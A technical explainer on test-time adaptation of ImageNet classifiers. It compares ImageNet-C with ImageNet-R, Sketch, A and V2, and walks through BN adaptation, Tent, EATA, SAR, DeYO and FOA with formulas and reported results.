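# Test-time adaptation on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2

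## What the four datasets change, and how ImageNet-C differs

Test-time adaptation is a family of methods that change a trained image classifier while it is in use. During training, a program shows the classifier a labelled photograph, compares its answer with the label, adjusts the network's parameters slightly, and repeats this over the whole training set. The ImageNet training set, the standard one in this field, has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, but test-time adaptation updates some of them. New images arrive in batches, and an algorithm uses each batch to adjust the network that has to classify it. The algorithm does this without the training photographs and without labels to check its predictions against.

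Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that unlabelled images can help when the same disturbance affects image after image, as when a hospital uses a different X-ray system or a self-driving car is in a sandstorm. The disturbance shifts the network's internal signals away from their training averages, and an algorithm can measure that shift on a batch of images and cancel some of it. Doing this to a ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network used as the standard comparison here, raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%.

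Those corrupted images come from ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set. The benefit is smaller on test sets of real images. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for its method on ViT-Base, a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other). The method's accuracy gain over the source model, which is the trained model before adaptation, was 10.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C, 5.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, 4.3 on ImageNet-R and zero on ImageNet-V2. The comparison did not include ImageNet-A.

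All five test sets are meant for classifiers trained on ImageNet. They differ in what their makers kept from ImageNet and what they replaced.

### ImageNet-C: the same photographs, damaged

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruption algorithms to the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, so ImageNet-C consists of 75 test sets of 50,000 images.

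ImageNet-C keeps ImageNet's photographs, labels and class list, and each of its test sets applies a single known corruption to the pixels. Every corrupted image therefore has a clean version, and if a model classifies the clean version correctly and the corrupted one incorrectly, the corruption caused the error. None of the other four datasets allows that inference. The corruptions are slightly impure because Hendrycks and Dietterich varied each one from image to image where they could (every fog cloud is unique) and saved the files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a trace of JPEG damage.

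They also made four hold-out corruptions, one per category, so that researchers can choose settings without looking at the 15 test corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Schneider and colleagues picked one of their settings this way, and Deng, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Gradients for Test-Time Adaptation via Test-Time Training Layers*, trained a component of their method on 128 unlabelled images from the hold-out corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), however, samples from all 19 corruptions, so its ImageNet-C scores cover more than the usual 15.

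Two scoring conventions are in circulation. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a corruption error, which adds up a model's error rates over the five severities of a corruption $c$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which means it makes roughly three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet. Its plain error rate is 60.8%. Many adaptation papers, including those of Niu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, skip the normalisation and give plain accuracy at severity 5 only. Accuracy still varies widely at that severity, with the unadapted ViT-Base getting 77.7% of images right under the brightness change and 32.6% under the contrast change.

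### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: new pictures in another style

ImageNet's annotators were told to accept photographs and reject paintings and drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which instead collects renditions (the "R") of ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr for a class name plus a word such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" or "toy". Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the images that showed the class, and graduate students checked the selected images by hand to remove wrong labels and images with more than one label. The dataset has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

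ImageNet-R keeps only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for practical reasons. Renditions of radiators are harder to find than renditions of strawberries, and with all 1,000 classes annotators would have to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. The remaining classes keep their names, but the images, their media and their textures are all new. A cartoon of a lighthouse is not an altered photograph, so it has no clean version.

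ImageNet-Sketch is more uniform. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes building it from Google Image queries for "sketch of" followed by the class name, for all 1,000 classes, and reports 50,000 images, 50 per class. It matches the ImageNet validation set in size and classes, but the paper notes that its images are independent of that set, so again no image has a counterpart in the validation set. Of the four real-image sets, it comes closest to ImageNet-C's arrangement of one change per test set, since nearly every image is meant to be a sketch. But people drew the sketches in many ways, and no formula turns the validation photographs into them.

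ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection, evidently ImageNet-Sketch, from which Hendrycks and colleagues first removed mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and an incorrectly collected "pirate ship" class. Gains on both sets are therefore measured partly on the same images, and anyone who runs ImageNet-Sketch unmodified can expect a few defective files.

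### ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

For ImageNet-A the pixels are untouched and the images are ordinary photographs. What Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, changed is the rule for which photographs get in. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Download many images for each of 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on users' own tags for the label.
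2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of every image. Delete the image if any crop gets the right answer, or if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Thin out repeated mistakes (Persian cat for lynx, for instance), so that each confusion appears at most 15 times.
4. Pick by hand the images that are clear, correctly labelled and show one class.

The dragonfly class began with 81,413 images. The ResNet-50 step left 8,925, thinning left 1,452, and hand selection left 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total. The graduate students classified about 90% of them correctly, so the images are hard for networks but mostly manageable for people.

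ImageNet-A also uses a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. As with ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes partly so that mistakes among them would be egregious. For ImageNet-R they also considered how easily they could find renditions of a class, while for ImageNet-A they avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), dated ones ("iPod") and ones that overlap ("honeycomb" and "bee"). The two lists therefore differ, and code written for one won't work for the other.

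### ImageNet-V2: the same recipe, ten years later

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues describe their attempt to build the ImageNet test set a second time. According to *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022), they showed crowd workers a class name and candidate photographs, some from a large new pool and some from the old validation set, and asked them to select the ones that belonged to the class. An image's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who select it.

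ImageNet-V2 has three test sets drawn from the new pool, each with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. "Matched Frequency" reproduces the distribution of selection frequencies of the old validation images in each class. "Threshold0.7" takes images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and "Top Images" takes the ten images with the highest frequency in each class. Matched Frequency is the version relevant here. Adaptation papers often write just "ImageNet-V2", but their ResNet-50 scores are around 63.2%, close to the 63.3% that *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* reports for a ResNet-50 on Matched Frequency.

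ImageNet-V2 keeps the class list, the medium and, as far as possible, the collection procedure fixed, and changes the photographs. The choice of photographs has a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that average model accuracy on images with a selection frequency between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 20 points lower than on the whole Matched Frequency set. Researchers dispute how much of the accuracy drop from ImageNet is due to this kind of selection.

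The labels are imperfect too. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) used an automatic procedure that flagged 292 of the 10,000 images for relabeling and 524 for removal, together about 8% of the set. These figures are a rough indication because they come from other classifiers, not human review. Still, an adaptation method is marked correct on a mislabeled image only when its prediction is wrong.

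| Test set | Images | Classes | Images per class | Batches of 64 | Kept from ImageNet validation | Replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C (each of 75) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 782 | photographs, labels, class list | pixels, by one known operation |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 782 | class list | every image; sketches only |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 150 on average | 469 | 200 class names | every image; many styles |
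| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 37.5 on average | 118 | 200 class names, photographic medium | which photographs |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 157 | class list, medium, collection procedure | which photographs |

The number of batches matters for any method that carries its changes forward from one batch to the next. With 64 images per batch, such a method gets 782 updates on one ImageNet-C test set and 118 on ImageNet-A. A small gain on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-V2, the two smallest sets, could partly reflect how few updates the method had.

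### What the unadapted models score

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, one for each class, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of the classes. A class mask discards the other 800 outputs, and the prediction is the highest of the 200 that remain. This is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the clean reference needs the same mask. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* does this for ImageNet-R, using the ordinary validation photographs of the same 200 classes because ImageNet-R images have no clean counterparts.

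The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on the reference set. A ResNet-50 gets 36.1% on ImageNet-R and 92.1% on the validation photographs of the same 200 classes, a drop of 56 points. Comparing ImageNet-R with the full validation set, where the model gets 76.1%, understates the drop as 40 points.

The table gives top-1 accuracy without adaptation. Most of the real-image figures come from *Tempora* (2026), a study of how adaptation methods perform under time limits, because it tested both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16×16-pixel patches) on the same data.

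| Test set | Class mask | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | ResNet-50 on matching clean images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, all five severities | none | 39.2 (Schneider and colleagues) | – | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | none | – | 55.5 (Niu and colleagues) | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise only, severity 5 | none | 3.0 (Niu and colleagues) | 56.8 (Niu and colleagues) | 76.1 |
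| ImageNet-V2 | none | 63.2 (*Tempora*) | 75.5 (*Tempora*) | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | none | – | 44.9 (Niu and colleagues) | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 classes (inferred) | 36.2 (*Tempora*) | 59.5 (*Tempora*) | 92.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 classes | 2.2 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 28.2, DeiT-base (Hendrycks and colleagues) | usually 90 or more |

Several entries need a warning.

*Tempora* appears to mask its ImageNet-R outputs to the dataset's 200 classes. Its 36.2% accuracy nearly matches the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported when they introduced the dataset, and their clean accuracy of 92.1% is what one would expect from a 200-way choice. If *Tempora* scored both its networks the same way, its 59.5% for the transformer is masked too. Niu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues also report 59.5%.

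The ResNet-50 cell for ImageNet-Sketch is empty because the two groups behind the 44.9% ran that dataset on ViT-Base only.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for ImageNet-A, because the networks used to filter the images fail on them by design. The transformer is DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, which is a different network from the one in the rows above. Deng and colleagues ran the usual ViT-Base on ImageNet-A, but their baseline can't be right. They report 0.1% accuracy before adaptation and 52.9% after Tent, a standard method that adjusts only the normalisation layers. Random guessing would give 0.5% among 200 classes and 0.1% among 1,000. The most likely explanation is that their scoring matched predictions to the wrong class numbers in the unadapted run. Whatever the cause, the 52.8-point difference doesn't measure the gain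 from adaptation.

The name "ViT-B/16" also doesn't identify one specific model. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) starts from a ViT-B/16 that scores 38.8% over 15 shifted test domains, evidently the ImageNet-C corruptions, while Niu and colleagues start from one that scores 55.5%. Both groups describe a network trained on ImageNet. Different pretrained weights or image preprocessing could explain the gap. From here on, "backbone" therefore means the architecture together with its particular weights.

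### Natural and synthetic are not the whole distinction

Papers on adaptation usually group the four real-image datasets together. *RADC* (2026), which adapts CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), calls all four "natural distribution shifts". The label is accurate in the sense that these shifts come from how people made or collected real images, whereas synthetic shifts come from filters applied afterwards.

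What counts as a shift depends on the training data. In *RADC*'s results, unadapted CLIP with a ViT-B/16 gets 74.0% on ImageNet-R, 66.7% on ImageNet and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R's shorter class list accounts for part of its score, but a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet photographs does far worse on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, even with the same shorter list.

Researchers disagreed about whether synthetic tests predict anything about natural shift. Earlier researchers, working with ImageNet-V2, had concluded that training techniques such as data augmentation do little for natural robustness. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a counterexample in which two augmentation methods together cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur correlate with results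 on real blur. On ImageNet-A, however, AugMix, one of the two methods, raises a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.8%, and training on images with the texture of paintings adds 0.13 points. Both sides were therefore right about different datasets, and "natural" is too broad a category to settle the disagreement.

A second distinction probably matters more for adaptation, which is whether a shift is systematic, meaning that it affects all images of a test set in much the same way. A natural shift can also be systematic, as in photographs from one out-of-focus camera. The shift in ImageNet-Sketch tends to be systematic, and the shift in ImageNet-R is less so, because a batch mixes tattoos with plush toys. The third step of the ImageNet-A filter is designed to spread out the mistakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the dataset's sources of shift as more heterogeneous than those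 of the corruption benchmarks. It is hard to name anything that the images of an ImageNet-V2 batch share and the old validation images lack.

Niu and colleagues' gains fit this reading only loosely. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R, by 5.0 points against 4.3, but the source model also made more errors on Sketch. The order reverses when each gain is divided by the source model's error rate. The method removed about 11% of the error on ImageNet-R, 9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 24% on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C improved much more than the other two on either measure, but R and Sketch are too close to support an argument about systematic shift.

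## How the adaptation methods work

Most adaptation methods benefit when a shift is systematic, because they estimate one correction from many images and apply it to all of them. They differ in what they change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists normalisation layers, prompts, small added adapters, the input images and the full set of parameters. BN adaptation changes the least, since it only replaces stored normalisation statistics and trains no parameters.

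### BN adaptation: new means and variances

A convolution in a ResNet-50 outputs channels, which are grids of numbers that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. A batch-normalisation layer then rescales each channel. For an activation $z$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it computes

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}},\qquad z'=\gamma\hat z+\beta$$

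where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift learned in training. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch. Afterwards the layer uses averages stored from the training set. Noise or blur moves the activations, the stored averages no longer bring the channel to mean 0 and variance 1, and every later layer receives inputs on the wrong scale.

Schneider and colleagues blend the stored (source) statistics with those of $n$ test images:

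$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

$N$ is a pseudo-sample size, so the stored training statistics count as much as $N$ test images. With $N=0$, the method ignores the training statistics, and as $N$ goes to infinity, it approaches the source model.

With $N=16$ and $n=64$, the stored statistics get weight 16/80 = 0.2 and the test batch gets 0.8. If a channel has stored mean 2 and variance 4, and noise raises the batch mean to 3 and variance to 9, the blended mean is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8 and the blended variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8. An activation of 5 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean under the stored statistics and 0.78 under the blended ones. With a single test image, the test weight would be 1/17, about 6%.

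The blend matters mainly for small batches. With $N=0$, Schneider and colleagues needed about 8 images to beat the unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and the benefit levelled off after 16 to 32. With the stored statistics blended in, even one image lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%. They recommend $N$ between 8 and 128 when $n$ is below 32. They report 50.7% accuracy for a ResNet-50 adapted with statistics from all 50,000 images of each test set, and 48.6% with batches of 8.

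BN adaptation relies on a batch whose images share a shift but not a class, because the layer re-centres each channel regardless of why its mean has moved. In a batch of only strawberries, the channels that respond to red are high because of the class, and re-centring them removes evidence that the classifier needs. The method also helps only when the stored statistics fit the test data badly. For a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation changed the mean corruption error from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger version it raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%.

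BN adaptation does not apply to vision transformers such as ViT-B/16. They use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each image separately, so they have no stored training statistics to replace.

### Tent: lowering the entropy of predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add learning to BN adaptation. Their loss is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

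$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log C$ when all $C$ classes are equally likely (6.9 for 1,000 classes). Tent updates only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalisation layers, less than 1% of a network's parameters. It processes each batch like this:

1. Normalise the batch with its own means and variances, discarding the stored ones, and compute the class probabilities.
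2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy over the batch and its gradient with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
4. Subtract the gradient times a learning rate from each parameter, and go on to the next batch.

(The diagram in the Tent paper prints the last step with a plus sign, which would raise the entropy. The text is clear that the aim is to lower it.)

The model predicts each batch before updating on it, so each update helps only later batches, and the first batch gets plain BN adaptation. Wang and colleagues chose this order because it needs one forward and one backward pass per image, while predicting again after the update would take a second forward pass.

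The labels never enter the loss, and a three-class example shows what follows from that. Let $s_k$ be the score that the network gives class $k$ before scores are turned into probabilities. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_k}=-p_k(\log p_k+H)$$

so a step downhill raises the score of any class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. Suppose the network gives an image the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for lynx, fox and dog. The entropy is 0.898 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.41, so only lynx gains.

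| | Lynx | Fox | Dog | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 |
| Change in score, step size 1 | +0.232 | −0.092 | −0.140 | |
| Probabilities after | 0.677 | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.807 |

If the image shows a lynx, the update has improved a right answer, and the usual training loss, $-\log$ of the true class's probability, falls from 0.51 to 0.39. If it shows a fox, the same update has strengthened a mistake, and that loss rises from 1.20 to 1.41. (Tent reaches the scores only through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the pressure on each image's scores is the same.)

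So the method works only if right answers dominate the gradient. Wang and colleagues argue that they do because confident predictions are more often correct, which they show on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a small 100-class image dataset. All images share $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so an adjustment driven by clear images can also move an unclear image to the right class if the same disturbance affects both. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent cut the error to 44.0%, against 49.9% for BN adaptation. But when Wang and colleagues adapted a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the source model already got 71.3% wrong, and adaptation raised the error to 79.8%.

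Tent also relies on a long stream. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests a ResNet-50 on the 15 corruptions at severity 5. Averaging the paper's error rates gives an accuracy of 33.5% for BN adaptation, 42.6% for online Tent and 30.6% for episodic Tent, which resets the model after every step. Episodic Tent was worse than BN adaptation on all 15 corruptions, so Tent's advantage comes entirely from accumulating small updates. On Gaussian noise, Tent reached 13.7% accuracy with a stream of 256 images, 20.9% with 10,000 and about 28% with the full 50,000, compared with 15.5% for BN adaptation on the full stream. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A each have no more than 10,000 images, so if they behaved like Gaussian noise, Tent would have gained less than half of its eventual advantage by the end of either set.

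### How a model collapses to a few classes

A network can trivially minimise entropy by putting all its probability on one class, whether or not the class is right. Wang and colleagues point out that optimising a single prediction leads to this, so they average the entropy over a batch with shared parameters. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not remove it, because a network that puts all its probability on the same class for every image in the batch also has zero entropy.

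The model collapses onto one class through a feedback loop. Suppose updates from earlier batches have raised the lynx score by 0.3 for every image. An image whose probabilities would have been 0.35 lynx, 0.45 fox and 0.20 dog now gets 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. Its gradient now pushes most strongly towards lynx, whereas without the bias it would have pushed towards fox and left lynx almost unchanged. The image therefore adds to the bias that changed its prediction, and the next batch starts from a network that favours lynx even more. If the early wrong answers favour several classes, the model can pass through a stage in which most predictions fall into a few classes.

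*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) documents this collapse in Tent. The experiment used images with Gaussian noise and a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics over groups of channels within a single image. At severity 3 the predictions stayed spread over the classes, but at severity 5 the network gradually assigned all images to one class. The size of the gradient jumped as the collapse began and then fell to almost zero. It fell because a prediction with all its probability on one class produces no gradient, so a collapsed model can't recover by further entropy minimisation.

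A long stream gives a method more time to adapt, but errors can also build up. In 2022 experiments, Niu and colleagues ran Tent through one corruption after another without resetting the model. After the first three corruptions, its accuracy fell to 0% on both clean and corrupted images. Severe shifts raise the risk because more of the early predictions are wrong. That should matter for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where about 98% of the source model's predictions are wrong, although the stream has only 118 batches, which leaves less time for a bias to build up.

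### EATA and ETA: choosing which images to learn from

EATA, the method of Niu and colleagues from 2022, keeps Tent's loss and its choice of parameters but does not learn from every image. In a preliminary test they adapted on only the most or least certain images of a stream, and found that very uncertain ones could lower accuracy. EATA therefore drops any image whose entropy is above a threshold $E_0$ and weights the rest:

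$$S^{\text{ent}}(x)=e^{E_0-H(x)}\ \text{ if } H(x)<E_0,\ \text{ otherwise } 0,\qquad E_0=0.4\log C$$

For 1,000 classes, $E_0$ is 2.76, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over about 16 classes. An image just under this threshold gets a weight of 1, and an image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8. Applying a 200-class mask before computing the entropy lowers $C$ to 200 and $E_0$ to 2.12, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over about 8 classes.

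The second filter removes redundant images. EATA keeps a running average $m$ of the model's predicted probabilities, giving each new batch a weight of 0.1. It skips an image if the cosine similarity between its probabilities and $m$ is 0.05 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors, so the filter keeps images whose predictions differ from the recent average.

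The effect of the 0.05 threshold depends on the number of classes, which matters for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A because they have only 200. If past predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, an image with all its probability on one class has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.032$ to their average and passes. If they are spread evenly over 200 classes, the lowest possible similarity is $1/\sqrt{200}=0.071$, so every image fails. Niu and colleagues use 0.4 on CIFAR-10, where the same calculation for ten classes gives a minimum of 0.32. On ImageNet-R, apparently with 0.05, they still updated on 14,847 of the 30,000 images, so the real average was not spread evenly over the 200 classes. The model may have favoured some of those classes or given some probability to the other 800. When a class mask is applied before the filter, counting the images that pass would show whether the threshold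 is too strict.

The last component is a penalty against forgetting. Before adaptation starts, EATA estimates how important each scale and shift $\theta_i$ is on clean images. It takes the model's own predictions on 2,000 unlabelled clean images as labels, computes the gradient of the ordinary training loss for each image, and averages the squared gradients into an importance $\omega_i$. The full objective is

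$$S(x)H(x)+\lambda\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the value before adaptation, $S(x)$ combines the two filters and $\lambda$ is 2,000 for ImageNet. Important parameters are thus expensive to move. ETA is EATA without this penalty.

The penalty requires data that Tent does not need. Niu and colleagues suggest using a detector to pick clean images out of the test stream, but *RDumb* (2023) reports that the official code computes the importances on clean ImageNet validation images. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted versions of these images, so on that benchmark the code uses clean versions of the test images, though not their labels.

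On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter and weights cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and the redundancy filter cut it to 65.0%. The redundancy filter mainly saved computation, reducing the images that needed a gradient from 26,694 to 19,121 of the 50,000. The saving is smaller in practice because the software library PyTorch computes gradients for the whole batch even when a mask discards some images. *Tempora* gives this as the reason ETA was no faster in its timing tests. The penalty barely changed accuracy on the corrupted images (ETA and EATA average 48.1% and 47.8% over the 15 corruptions). It helped on clean images afterwards, and on long streams without a reset, where EATA held its accuracy while Tent's fell to zero. ETA and EATA should therefore score about the same on the four datasets if the model is reset before each one.

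EATA needs a stream with enough confident, mostly correct predictions, spread over many classes. It also has the same batch requirement as BN adaptation. With one image per batch, both Tent and ETA reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise to 0.1%, from 2.2% without adaptation. Computing the update over a sliding window of the last 64 images raised ETA's accuracy to 32.4%.

Implementations of EATA use different settings. The 2023 paper by Niu and colleagues gives $E_0=0.1\log 1000$ for its EATA baseline, which admits only predictions at least about as concentrated as an even split between two classes. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) found in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* that methods sometimes fail catastrophically when their settings were chosen for a different scenario.

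### SAR: staying stable on difficult streams

SAR (Niu et al., 2023) was motivated by three kinds of stream on which batch normalisation fails: those that mix several kinds of shift, those with very small batches, and those whose class balance changes over time. In all three, a batch's mean and variance are poor estimates. The extreme case of changing balance is a stream sorted by class. On such a stream from ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 2.1%. The four real-image datasets store each class in its own folder, so a script that reads them without shuffling produces a stream sorted by class.

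Group and layer normalisation avoid the problem because they normalise each image separately, and Niu and colleagues recommend adapting networks that use them. These networks can still collapse, however. When adapted with Tent on severely corrupted images, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation collapsed even on a well-shuffled stream, where the version with batch normalisation improved. SAR was designed to prevent this collapse and adapts the scales and shifts of group and layer normalisation.

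The collapses began with a few images that produced very large gradients. Filtering directly on gradient size is hard, because the typical size varies with the model and the shift, so SAR filters on entropy, with the same $0.4\log 1000$ threshold as EATA. Some confident images with large gradients still get through. To limit their damage, SAR steers the parameters towards a flat region of the loss, where a sudden step in a bad direction barely changes the predictions. It minimises the worst entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\Theta$,

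$$\min_\Theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(x;\Theta+\epsilon),\qquad \rho=0.05$$

and approximates the inner maximum with one extra pass:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the entropy at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters temporarily by $\rho\,g/\|g\|$, the direction in which entropy rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to the original parameters and apply the second gradient there.

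A collapsed model has extremely low entropy, so SAR tracks a running average of the entropy loss, with weight 0.9 on the old value and 0.1 on the new one, and restores the original scales and shifts when this average drops below 0.2. In SAR, Niu and colleagues also freeze the top layers, such as the last stage of a ResNet-50, because those layers are more sensitive.

They added the components one at a time on a class-sorted stream of ImageNet-C. Their ViT-Base scores 29.9% without adaptation, much lower than the 55.5% of the ViT-Base in the 2024 paper. Plain entropy minimisation reached 47.6%, the entropy filter raised that to 53.1%, the flat-region step to 54.5% and the reset rule to 58.2%. The reset rule's gain came entirely from snow and frost, where the model had collapsed despite the filter and the flat-region step. On a group-normalised ResNet-50, the reset rule added nothing and the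 flat-region step added 5.3 points.

SAR thus depends less on the batch than EATA does, but it still assumes that enough predictions fall below the entropy threshold and that most of these are right. On an ordinary shuffled stream with a single corruption, its advantage over Tent is small. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports accuracies of 43.9% for SAR, 43.1% for Tent and 47.8% for EATA in this setting, using a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation.

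*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR to address a second form of collapse, in the network's internal features. Its method, SAR², stores prototype features and adds penalties for redundancy and inequity among them.

### DeYO and CMF: other ways to weight images

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* introduces DeYO ("Destroy Your Object") to address a weakness that all the entropy filters share. A network can be very confident in a wrong answer when it relies on something, such as a background, that went with the class in training but no longer does. The paper tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark that controls how often each type of bird appears against each type of background. In the group of images with the lowest accuracy, the most confident quarter, which an entropy filter would keep, was the least accurate.

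DeYO tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them to make an image $x'$, and measures how much the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ drops:

$$\text{PLPD}(x)=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x')$$

If the probability of "waterbird" is 0.90 before shuffling and 0.85 after, the bird's outline contributed little to the prediction, and the PLPD (the drop in probability) is 0.05. If the probability falls to 0.20, the PLPD is 0.70. DeYO learns only from images with an entropy below one threshold and a PLPD above another, and weights them by $e^{E_0-H(x)}+e^{\text{PLPD}(x)}$, where $E_0$ is a normalising constant that can differ from the entropy threshold. Computing the PLPD needs one extra forward pass.

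On the worst-performing Waterbirds group, the source model scored 64.9%, Tent 54.1%, EATA 52.4% and DeYO 73.9%. The difference is much smaller on ImageNet-C, where DeYO scored 48.6% and EATA 47.8% on the shuffled stream. DeYO assumes that shape means the same in training and test images. That is plausible for ImageNet-Sketch, whose images are mostly outlines, but less clearly so for an origami animal in ImageNet-R. DeYO also doesn't rule out collapse. With one image per batch and a group-normalised ResNet-50, its accuracy on fog was 20.7% with a spread of 26.8 points between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't.

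Lee and Chang's CMF (2024) also departs from a plain average of entropies. *Tempora* describes CMF's objective as "diversity- and certainty-weighted", so, much like ETA, it gives more weight to images whose predictions are confident and differ from the others. The diversity weighting relies on a stream that mixes many classes, because on a class-sorted stream a correct model should make similar predictions.

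### FOA: adaptation without gradients

FOA is the method that gained 10.8 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on ImageNet-V2 with a ViT-Base. Niu and colleagues designed it in 2024 for devices such as phones, which often can't compute gradients or change a network's weights. All the weights stay fixed, and FOA instead learns a prompt, a few extra vectors placed in front of the image patches at the transformer's input. (CLIP methods also tune prompts, but usually text ones.)

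For each batch, FOA draws several candidate prompts from a normal distribution and runs the batch through the network once per candidate. It scores each candidate by the entropy of the predictions plus a penalty for every layer:

$$\sum_{x}H(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\left(\|\mu_i-\mu_i^S\|_2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_i^S\|_2\right)$$

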